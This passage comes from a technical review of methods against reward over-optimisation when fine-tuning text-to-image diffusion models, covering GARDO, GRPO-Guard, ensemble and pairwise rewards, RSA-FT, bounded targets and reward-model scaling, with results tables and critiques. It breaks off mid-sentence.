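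Early stopping also has practical drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues object that it depends on someone inspecting samples during training, which doesn't scale, and Wang and colleagues add that it may end training before the generator has learned all it can from the reward. Developers can combine early stopping with a KL penalty, as Ban and colleagues did when they picked the best of five checkpoints. Clark and colleagues scaled back the trained weights instead and got better results than with either method.

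### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every picture, including those whose high scores are deserved. GARDO, by He and colleagues, tries to find the undeserved ones by comparing the training reward $\tilde R$ with other reward models $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_K$. Let $w$ be the share of the current batch that a picture beats on a given scorer. The picture's uncertainty is

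$$U(x_i)=w(\tilde R(x_i))-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w(\hat R_n(x_i)).$$

GARDO uses two extra scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If a picture beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is $0.95-(0.30+0.20)/2=0.70$. The formula uses ranks, so the scorers can have different scales. GARDO applies the penalty to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty, and adjusts this share slightly as the average uncertainty changes. The generator is never trained to raise the two extra scores directly.

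The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward still influence the training, and their influence grows as the training succeeds. Once nearly every picture in a batch has a perfect score on the training reward, almost none scores higher than another, so $w(\tilde R)$ is close to zero for all of them. The most "uncertain" pictures are then those to which the two models give the lowest scores.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 updates. He and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model eventually holds back a generator that has overtaken it. However, moving the reference also removes the overall limit on distance. If the penalty covered every picture and each round of training ran to its optimum, the result after $n$ rounds would be

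$$p_n(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{n\tilde R(x)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum of a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. In the turtle example, $\beta=0.05$ kept the written "6" at about 0.5% of the frequency of the correct picture. After three full rounds, it would be 16 times as common as the correct picture. GARDO's rounds are too short to reach an optimum, but the calculation shows how much depends on the two extra scorers recognising the exploit.

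Another component rewards variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Other advantages are left unchanged, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange pictures unless they also score well. He and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 updates on GenEval.

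| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

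PickScore and HPSv3 are the most useful columns for detecting exploits, because GARDO uses neither in training. The GARDO paper also reports aesthetic scores and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses those two scorers to choose which images to penalise. GARDO avoided most of the drop in HPSv3. Its diversity exceeded the untrained generator's, but the diversity measure uses DINOv3, the same image encoder that GARDO uses for its variety component, so another encoder might show a smaller gain.

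The run that penalised every picture had the best PickScore and HPSv3 values, but it had reached only 0.81 on GenEval, so training may have had less opportunity to degrade its pictures. Liu and colleagues' penalised run reached 0.95, with PickScore on DrawBench no lower than before training. Their GenEval curves extend to about 5,000 updates, on three times as many GPUs as GARDO used. GARDO's advantage over a well-tuned ordinary penalty therefore seems to be mainly speed.

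On the text task, GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75 after 600 updates, compared with 0.86 and 9.89 for the ordinary penalty. When He and colleagues continued to 1,400 updates, GARDO's accuracy rose to 0.96, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.51 and its PickScore fell from 22.41 to 22.31. These declines are small, but they are consistent with some exploits getting past the gate.

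A moving reference has a clearer benefit when the untrained generator almost never succeeds. He et al. trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the untrained generator drew correctly 1% of the time. The success rate was 38% with GARDO, 28% without a penalty, 27% with an ordinary penalty of 0.01 and 9% with an ordinary penalty of 0.04. A strong fixed penalty suppresses rare successes as well as rare exploits, as the tilt formula predicts.

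### Changing the updates instead of the objective

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of over-optimisation in how training assigns credit to denoising steps. In DDPO, every step gets the score of the finished picture as its reward. Their method, TDPO, trains a small critic network to predict that score from each half-finished picture. A step's reward is the final score minus the critic's prediction, so a step gets little credit for an outcome that was already likely.

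A variant, TDPO-R, periodically resets some of the critic's neurons to new random values. Resetting active neurons reduced over-optimisation, while resetting dormant ones, which never respond to any input, made it worse. Zhang and colleagues had expected the dormant neurons to be the harmful ones, as earlier work on reinforcement learning had suggested. They infer that the active neurons had overfitted to early training and that the dormant ones limited over-optimisation.

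Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2024 compared methods at equal training reward by plotting a held-out score against the training score. Both TDPO and TDPO-R did better than DDPO and AlignProp, a reward-gradient method. In a run that rewarded the aesthetic score and used ImageReward as the held-out scorer, resetting active neurons worked better than adding a KL penalty. That result comes from a single comparison using two automatic scores, and resetting neurons has had limited relevance since the field moved to GRPO, which has no critic to reset.

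GRPO-Guard, from Wang and colleagues, addresses a fault in GRPO itself. Each batch of pictures serves for several small updates, so training keeps track of the ratio

$$r_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

which compares a step's probability now with its probability when the generator made the picture. Clipping is supposed to stop an update from going too far. Once the ratio for a good picture rises above $1+\varepsilon$, the picture stops pushing the weights, and the same happens to a bad picture below $1-\varepsilon$. This works only if the ratios are centred on 1.

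For the normal distributions in Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues show that

$$\log r_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}},$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the shift in the centre of the step since the picture was made and $z$ is the random noise drawn at that step. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so the typical ratio drifts below 1 as soon as the generator changes. Good pictures then hardly ever reach the upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, Flow-GRPO never clipped a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ at any denoising step, although it often clipped ratios below $1-\varepsilon$ at the last one. Training could keep reinforcing whatever scored well with nothing to check it.

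The formula also shows that the ratio's spread depends on the noise level, so clipping is frequent in late, low-noise steps and rare in early ones. Update size varies too, by a factor of about 20 between steps, so a few steps can dominate training.

GRPO-Guard adds the missing first term back and multiplies by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which leaves only $-\Delta\mu\cdot z$. This centres the log ratio on zero and gives it a similar spread at every step. It then reweights the steps so that their updates differ by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 20. In ablations on the text task, centring the ratios alone slowed the decline in held-out scores, and equalising the spread slowed it further. An earlier reweighting scheme designed only to speed up learning made the decline start earlier.

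The following table gives the average of three held-out scores (HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the untrained generator gets 1. None of the runs used a KL penalty.

| Generator and reward | Training score, standard → GRPO-Guard | Held-out average, standard → GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
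| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard recovered most or all of the loss in three of the four runs that had one, but only about a third of it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval. Some of the improvement may come from its lower learning rate, although its reweighted updates make the two rates hard to compare. People also compared its pictures with those from the badly over-optimised standard run, judging 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall. These votes don't show whether its pictures were as good as the untrained generator's.

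Wang and colleagues describe the hacking of PickScore as relatively minor and allow larger updates for it. Their three held-out scores support this, but all come from other models of human preference, which probably share some of PickScore's errors. The distorted bodies in their samples and PickScore's failure on FLUX.2-dev suggest more serious harm. PickScore may do less harm than an object detector or a text reader, but those ignore the look of the picture altogether, so the comparison is weak evidence that the harm is minor.

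Even when clipping works, it also can't change the direction of training. It compares the generator with its own recent version rather than the original reference model, so it limits the size of each update but not the total distance the generator moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't eliminate hacking that stems from the reward model. In their supplementary test on the text task, a KL penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and GRPO-Guard did better than Flow-GRPO when both had the penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.04, nominally ten times the value Liu and colleagues give, though the two teams may scale the penalty differently. A weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap.

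### Penalties on the output distribution

The velocity penalty compares how two generators denoise, while users see only the finished pictures. Passaro and colleagues keep that penalty for stability and add a second one on the pictures themselves. In one version, each picture $x$ gets a bonus of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\rho(x,x')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\rho(x,y)\right],$$

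where $p$ is the trained generator's current output distribution and $\rho$ is a power of the distance between two pictures in the generator's compressed internal form. The first term rewards a picture for differing from the generator's other pictures for the same prompt. The second takes reward away if it differs from the reference model's. When the two distributions are identical, the terms cancel and every picture gets a bonus of zero. This version, based on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs only eight reference pictures per prompt and no additional network.

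Another version uses DreamSim and rewards pictures only for differing from the generator's other pictures, and does not pull the generator towards the reference model. The results below are for GenEval prompts, and each was measured at the first checkpoint to reach the stated score. Results for the three methods above RAM come from single checkpoints.

| Training | Diversity at 0.95 | Drift at 0.95 | Diversity at 0.96 | Drift at 0.96 |
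|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | 0.302 | – |
| AWM | 0.095 | 159 | – | – |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 144 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 114 | – | – |
| RAM, $\beta=2$ | 0.170 | 117 | 0.174 | 120 |
| RAM, $\beta=3$ | 0.184 | 113 | not reached | not reached |
| RAM with MMD, $\beta=2$ | 0.200 | 111 | 0.196 | 111 |
| RAM with DreamSim, $\beta=2$ | 0.218 | 115 | 0.225 | 114 |

With the strongest KL penalty that still let it reach a score of 0.95, RAM lost 39% of the untrained generator's diversity. Flow-GRPO lost about half, and AWM, another method that trains on noised copies of finished pictures, lost more than two-thirds. The new penalties increase diversity most at a score of 0.96, where the DreamSim version's diversity is 29% higher than RAM's but still a quarter lower than the untrained generator's.

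The drift figures are harder to interpret because a Fréchet distance computed from only 64 pictures per prompt would be well above zero even for two batches from the same generator, and Passaro and colleagues don't give that baseline. The differences between methods are informative, but a drift of 113 doesn't by itself show how far the generator moved. By this measure, the new penalties helped only a little on GenEval. They helped more on text rendering, where drift was 137 for the best RAM run, 125 for the MMD version, and 121 for a version based on the Fréchet distance itself.

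The overhead is small, at 3% to 9% per update. The MMD version reached 0.95 on GenEval in 7% more time than RAM with $\beta=3$. But developers have to tune the new penalty together with the old one, because both pull the generator towards the reference model.

### Losing diversity without losing quality

A generator can lose diversity while each of its pictures remains good, and the remedies above affect quality and diversity differently. For example, when He and colleagues tested GARDO with DiffusionNFT, 400 updates on GenEval raised HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17 and GenEval accuracy to 0.95, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57. Without any penalty, HPSv3 fell to 5.66 and diversity to 11.78. GARDO therefore prevented the loss of quality, as far as HPSv3 can measure it, but only a small part of the loss of diversity.

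Two papers show the same contrast for Flow-GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the penalty kept quality scores close to or above their original values. In Passaro and colleagues' tests, a Flow-GRPO checkpoint with the same GenEval accuracy had half the untrained generator's diversity. The penalty's weighting may contribute, since it only lightly penalizes changes in the early steps that decide the layout, but nobody has tested this.

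Some loss of diversity is desirable. For the prompt "four apples", some of the untrained generator's diversity comes from pictures with three or five apples, which training ought to remove. A fairer baseline would be the diversity among the untrained generator's correct pictures, which Passaro and colleagues don't report. But removing incorrect pictures can't explain the whole loss. On DrawBench, whose prompts were not part of the training, RAM with $\beta=3$ lost 22% of its diversity and Flow-GRPO lost 31%.

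The training method matters even when the intended optimum stays the same. Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, aim for the usual exponential tilt but get there by minimising the variance of

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}}{p_\theta(x)},$$

applied to each denoising step. The variance is zero exactly when $p_\theta$ is the tilted distribution, because the fraction is then the same for every picture. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with two versions of this method, which assign rewards to intermediate steps differently, and with GRPO.

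| Training | HPS v2 | CLIPScore | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| Variance method, first version | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| Variance method, second version | 0.282 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

The first version achieved a slightly higher reward than GRPO with more diversity and almost no loss of CLIPScore. The second raised the reward the most but also lost the most diversity and CLIPScore. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like GRPO, is still vulnerable to reward hacking.

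Whether a loss of diversity counts as reward hacking depends on what people are asked to judge. Someone who sees one picture per prompt may well prefer the narrower generator, but someone who requests four to choose from gets little from four copies of the same composition. Keeping the generator close to the reference model preserves variety, but Passaro and colleagues warn that it also preserves any biases the reference model had.

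## Trials of ensembles, pairwise judges and more robust reward models

Limiting how far a generator can move during training makes the score's errors harder to exploit but doesn't correct them. Developers can instead change the score by combining several scorers, comparing images rather than rating each one separately, smoothing or capping the score, or building a better scorer.

### Adding scores together

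An ensemble of $K$ scorers can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a charge for disagreement:

$$\bar R=\frac1K\sum_{k}R_k,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_k R_k,\qquad R_{\text{dis}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K).$$

Suppose three scorers on a common scale give a correct picture 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and an exploit 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The average favours the exploit, 1.2 to 0.9, because its one very high score outweighs the two low ones. The minimum favours the correct picture, 0.8 to 0.2, and so does the disagreement penalty with $\lambda=1$, 0.82 to −0.08. None of these rules helps if all three scorers overrate the exploit. The minimum can also reject a good picture because a single scorer underrates it.

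Developers of image generators nearly always add the scores from different reward models together. Nobody seems to have published a trial that trains an image generator on the lowest score, or on a reward reduced when the models disagree, although GARDO, by He and colleagues, uses disagreement to choose which images to penalise.

Adding rewards together has worked poorly. Training on HPS plus an object detector still produced oversaturated images, and Hong and colleagues conclude that ensembles only partly reduce hacking. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a mix of rewards, it won only 29.0% of comparisons with the model before this training.

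*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tests a weighted sum of rewards with ten human judges. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on single rewards and on a weighted sum of four (CLIP, HPS and two newer preference models, ICT and HP). The judges compared pictures from these generators with pictures from the team's own method, which won 76.3% of comparisons with the untrained generator. Dividing the odds, as with the *Arena-T2I Hard* votes, gives an estimate of how often each of the other trained generators would beat the untrained one.

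| Training reward | Wins for the team's own method | Estimated win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| HP | 61.3% | 67% |
| HPS | 74.2% | 53% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 79.6% | 45% |

All the published percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each comparison probably used 93 votes. If so, the true figure for the sum could be anywhere from 29% to 62%. Based on the same votes, HP alone would beat the sum about 71% of the time (range 56% to 83%), so adding three more scorers to HP probably made the pictures worse. CLIP predicted only 60% of human choices in the team's tests, against 88% for HP, so much of the sum's weight went to a poor predictor of those choices.

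### How far scorers share their errors

Even an ensemble of good scorers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If every scorer's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scorers' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1K+\left(1-\frac1K\right)\rho\right].$$

With four scorers, the typical error halves if $\rho=0$ but shrinks by only 12% if $\rho=0.7$. At $\rho=0.7$, adding more scorers could not bring the total reduction above 16%.

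The correlation is likely to be high. *ReNO* (2024) adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise four rewards at once, and three of them (HPS v2, PickScore and a version of CLIPScore) use the same CLIP design. If that CLIP encoder gives two different pictures nearly the same vector, scorers built on it will have trouble telling the pictures apart, whatever votes the scorers were trained on.

Reward models that share an encoder don't always share exploits, though. When the Pareto team trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. HPS derives from CLIP, but training it on human choices had changed it enough that it didn't reward what the generator had learned.

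There seem to be no direct measurements of how strongly image scorers' errors correlate. The nearest evidence comes from *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained a scorer on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3 but used a different network. *DiT-Reward* turned the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model by passing a picture's compressed form through it and adding a small network to convert its internal features into a score. This model predicted people's choices slightly better than HPSv3 did (77.6% against 76.9% on HPSv3's own test).

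They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each scorer, using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the pictures every 60 updates. Both judges rated the DiT-Reward run highest at all 18 checkpoints. Its GPT-5 ratings averaged 7.41, compared with 7.18 for the HPSv3 run and 7.29 for the untrained generator, so training against HPSv3 lowered the average GPT-5 rating.

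Visible reward hacking appeared at about the same point in both runs, around update 1,020. In both, faces and objects turned rigidly towards the viewer, invented details piled up and the pictures drifted into a few favoured styles. Other exploits differed. HPSv3 led to heavy saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, stray faces and a weaker match with the prompt. An average of the two scorers might cancel some of the colour errors, but it would probably still reward the rigid faces. (The common exploits needn't all come from the human choices, because the generator and the training method were also the same.)

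Scorers with different encoders can still make the same error if the people whose ratings trained them had similar tastes. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments described next, training with HPS v2 as the reward oversaturated the images, yet PickScore, the aesthetic score and the BLIP-based ImageReward all rose. Combining scorers that measure different things, such as a preference reward and a checklist, therefore looks more promising than combining several models of general preference.

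### Trivial score gaps and pairwise judges

Another problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which hides how far apart they are. The scores 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273 get the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29, although the gaps in the second group are 30 times as large.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They point out that HPS v2's scores vary less within a group than those of the VLM-based UnifiedReward, and that HPS v2 also led to hacking sooner. Picture quality began to collapse at around step 160 under HPS v2, while the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark under UnifiedReward.

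Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A VLM looks at every pair of pictures in a group of $G$ and picks the better one, and each picture's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ preferred to }x_j].$$

They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with this reward and with several ordinary ones. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check specific points in pictures for 600 prompts. On a sample of 400 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of five people 83% of the time.

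| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
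| Win rates from the pairwise VLM | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The pairwise judge came first on every measure. The last three columns also improved for the oversaturated HPS v2 generator, so they can't establish that the pairwise judge avoided hacking. The sample pictures, which kept FLUX.1-dev's original look, and the two prompt-following benchmarks are better evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report any human votes on the trained generators.

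It is less clear that the method works for the reason they give. They argue that win rates prevent the amplification of tiny gaps because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. But their method still divides by the standard deviation. Converting the scores 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273 into win rates gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the resulting advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as without the conversion.

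Win rates computed from scores limit the influence of outliers. If one picture in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores and 1.53 with win rates. A new exploit that earns an exceptional score would therefore spread more slowly. This may be why the UnifiedReward pictures darkened much less when Wang and colleagues trained on win rates computed from the same scores.

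Switching from scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 came with the new judge. A VLM comparing two near-identical pictures may choose more or less at random, and random choices largely cancel out over many prompts. A slight but constant bias in a scorer, such as one toward dark pictures, doesn't cancel out, because it pushes the generator in the same direction every time. Win rates will also pass on any constant bias in the pairwise VLM.

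Removing the division altogether is another option, but He and colleagues found that this barely slowed the damage from a GenEval reward.

A group of eight pictures contains 28 pairs, and a group of 16 contains 120. Wang and colleagues timed the scoring with four groups per update and the judge running on four separate GPUs. Scoring took 7 seconds per update instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. The number of requests shows that the VLM compared each pair only once. Running every pair in both orders, as Ban and colleagues do to counter position bias, would double the number of comparisons.

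### Flattening the score

RSA-FT, from Kim and Sim, targets a different weakness, the narrow peaks that adversarial images exploit. It is designed for reward-gradient training and replaces a picture's score with the lowest score among slightly altered copies:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|.$$

In the approximation on the right, a picture loses score in proportion to how steeply its score changes with its pixels. If $\rho=0.01$, an exploit with a score of 0.35 and a slope of 8 drops to 0.27, while an ordinary picture with a score of 0.30 and a slope of 1 drops only to 0.29 and now ranks higher. AugCLIP works similarly, but it averages over random alterations, while RSA-FT uses the worst one.

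RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. In each update, it finds the small change to the weights that lowers the score most and makes a picture with the changed weights. It then alters the picture's pixels in the direction that lowers the score, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The reward model does not change.

Kim and Sim trained several generators on HPS v2 and used PickScore and ImageReward as held-out scorers. The arrows in the table show the effect of adding RSA-FT to a training method.

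| Generator and method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| with AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| with DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| with ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| SDXL, untrained | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.92 |
| with ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.04 → 1.11 |
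| Stable Diffusion 3, untrained | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.12 |
| with ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.15 → 1.17 |

RSA-FT raised every score in every row, including the score used in training, which makes it harder to tell how much it reduces hacking. If RSA-FT only removed exploits, the training score should have fallen or stayed level. It may also help the training methods learn, particularly AlignProp, which had barely raised its own reward without it. A comparison at equal HPS scores would separate the two effects. Most rows also had little hacking to reduce, since only AlignProp had pushed a held-out score clearly below the untrained generator's.

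In a test with 17 raters, people preferred the pictures made with RSA-FT in 57% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the generator, the training method and whether they judged looks or the match with the prompt. Kim and Sim say the test was too small for firm conclusions. It also compared RSA-FT only with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether either one improved on the untrained generator. They don't report how much more computation RSA-FT needs, but each update requires extra gradient computations and probably takes two or three times as long.

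RSA-FT defends against fine noise and fragile textures, but flattening cannot remove an error that survives small changes to the pixels, such as too high a score for an oversaturated sunset or a large "6" beside a turtle.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

Preference rewards give no natural stopping point for training, because their scores are only meaningful for comparing pictures made from the same prompt. A score of 0.3 may be poor for one prompt and the best possible for another.

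The Pareto team made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the scores covered clearly different ranges from prompt to prompt. They argue that training every prompt towards one global target causes hacking, because once a generator reaches the highest legitimate score for a prompt, it can get closer to the target only by exploiting the scorer.

Their account of earlier methods is doubtful on one point. They describe those methods as minimising $C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$, with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. But $C$ has no effect on the gradient, so varying it by prompt would not change training. The problem is that this objective always rewards a higher score. A target affects training only if the objective stops rewarding higher scores once the generator reaches it.

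Their own method supplies such a target. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the four reward models score them. The team keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures for which no other picture scores at least as high on every model and higher on at least one. During training, an optimal-transport calculation matches new pictures that fall short of the frontier with points on it, so as to minimize the total squared distance between their scores. Training then reduces that distance.

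Meanwhile, GPT-4o checks at fixed intervals for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the team drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgments matched experts' on 90.5% of 200 test samples. Once only the two strong rewards, ICT and HP, remain, the frontier starts to include the generator's newest pictures.

This last stage gives up some of the protection of a ceiling taken from the untrained generator's pictures, which can't include exploits that only training produces. The ceiling now rises with the generator's own scores, so if a new exploit scored highly on both ICT and HP, it would join the frontier and become a target for other pictures.

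After training, 48.0% of the pictures beat the untrained generator's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone. Only 17.1% beat them on all four scores, and the method lost to the untrained generator on CLIP more often than it won. If the scores were independent and each equally likely to go either way, 25% would win on both ICT and HP and about 6% on all four. The human votes are better evidence for the method, since people preferred it to the untrained generator and to all six other trained versions tested against it. They preferred it to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time, which is only just outside the range of chance.

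The method adds little time or expense. Building the first frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each update took 6.18 seconds instead of 6.0. Each check by GPT-4o cost 1.5 cents.

### A bounded target, and a scorer fitted to the generator

Developers can also cap the reward directly. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, train generators to express a requested attribute more strongly, such as an oil-painting style. Their reward model recognises the attribute, and they convert its score $R$ into

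$$B(R)=-\eta\,\log\!\left(1+e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right),$$

where $T$ is the target and $\eta$ sets how gradually the reward levels off. They set $T$ to the score that a quarter of real examples of the attribute exceed. Far below the target, an extra point of $R$ is worth a full point. At the target it is worth half a point, and at $T+4\eta$ only about 0.02, so the generator gains almost nothing by making a painting look more painted than real ones do.

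In a test on anime-style video, training raised an attribute score from 59.3 to 69.5 without the cap and to 68.7 with it. VBench, a general measure of video quality, fell from 0.617 to 0.577 without the cap and to 0.589 with it, so the cap prevented a little over a quarter of the loss. Both trained versions beat the untrained generator on another quality measure, VideoScore2, and the capped one scored highest. For images, Weng and colleagues report that the cap prevented the late drop in quality that uncapped training caused.

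Ordinary GRPO would undo much of the cap. Once a group of pictures has passed the target, their capped scores are nearly equal, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the tiny gaps back up to full size, as with scores of 0.270 and 0.271. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a constant that they measure at the start of each training stage. This fixes the illusory advantage more directly than win rates do. On a smaller video generator, their version had an attribute score of 71.7, compared with 67.2 for ordinary Flow-GRPO. It also had a better VBench score, but a slightly lower VideoScore2.

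Their other proposal is to favor real training images that resemble the generator's output, because a reward model fitted to real photographs may misjudge generated pictures. For each prompt, the generator makes two pictures from the same starting noise, one with the requested attribute and one without. They then give more weight to real images close to these pictures, and add pairs of real images with similar content, only one of which has the attribute.

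The table shows the attribute score for three attributes, with HPSv3 as a rough check on quality.

| Scorer's training examples | Muscular | HPSv3 | Oil painting | HPSv3 | Vintage faded | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator untrained | 51.8 | 9.47 | 51.3 | 10.82 | 50.7 | 11.56 |
| Ordinary real images | 57.3 | 9.34 | 74.5 | 9.79 | 72.9 | 10.11 |
| Generated images only | 55.0 | 8.98 | 67.1 | 9.23 | 62.2 | 10.85 |
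| Real images chosen to suit the generator | 62.9 | 9.55 | 76.1 | 10.15 | 74.4 | 10.81 |

Choosing suitable real images gave stronger attributes and less loss of quality than ordinary ones did. Some of the remaining drop in HPSv3 score for faded photographs may not reflect a real loss of quality, since HPSv3 tends to give higher scores to strong colour.

Using only generated images gave the weakest attributes. Nobody had labelled these images, and a picture counted as a positive example if its prompt requested the attribute, whether or not the attribute appeared. The result therefore doesn't contradict the case for labelling the generator's own pictures. All of these results come from automatic measures. The method also needs a clearly defined attribute with real examples to set a target, and general appeal has no such examples.

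### Whether larger reward models resist hacking

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that the size of the reward model is the main defence against exploitation. They built reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters from a family of VLMs. Each model takes two pictures for the same prompt, along with written criteria, and is asked whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". In training, the comparison picture is the best of several that the generator made beforehand.

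They report that larger reward models led to better pictures and less hacking. Their evidence on hacking is that reward scores stayed widely spread late in training with the large models. A generator that has collapsed onto one high-scoring kind of picture gets nearly the same score every time, so they interpret a wide spread as a sign that this hasn't happened. At 2 billion parameters, the spread was wider with the yes-or-no design than with a model that outputs a score directly.

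The spread of scores can reveal a loss of variety, but it is a poor measure of quality. It would be wide if only half of a generator's pictures contained an exploit, and narrow if every picture became excellent. The claim that the spread proves resistance to hacking is therefore too strong.

The design of the reward may also matter more than its size. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward levels off once a picture clearly beats its comparison picture, much as Weng and colleagues' capped score does.

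Larger proxy rewards did help in Gao and colleagues' experiments on language models, where they declined more slowly under optimisation. But a larger network fitted to the same votes still has not been fitted to any votes on the strange pictures that a generator produces during training. It may extrapolate better because it has learned more about images in general, or it may be confidently wrong. When Ban and colleagues used their 27-billion-parameter Arena reward alone, FLUX.2-dev still declined. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter scorer was also visibly hacked.

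### What one production team combined

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a commercial-scale image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team uses separate VLM scorers for prompt match, aesthetic quality and portraits. The prompt-match scorer ignores beauty and caps the score of any picture with a missing object or a wrong count. The portrait scorer checks for wrong finger counts and distorted faces.

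To combine the scorers, they standardise each one within a group of pictures before adding:

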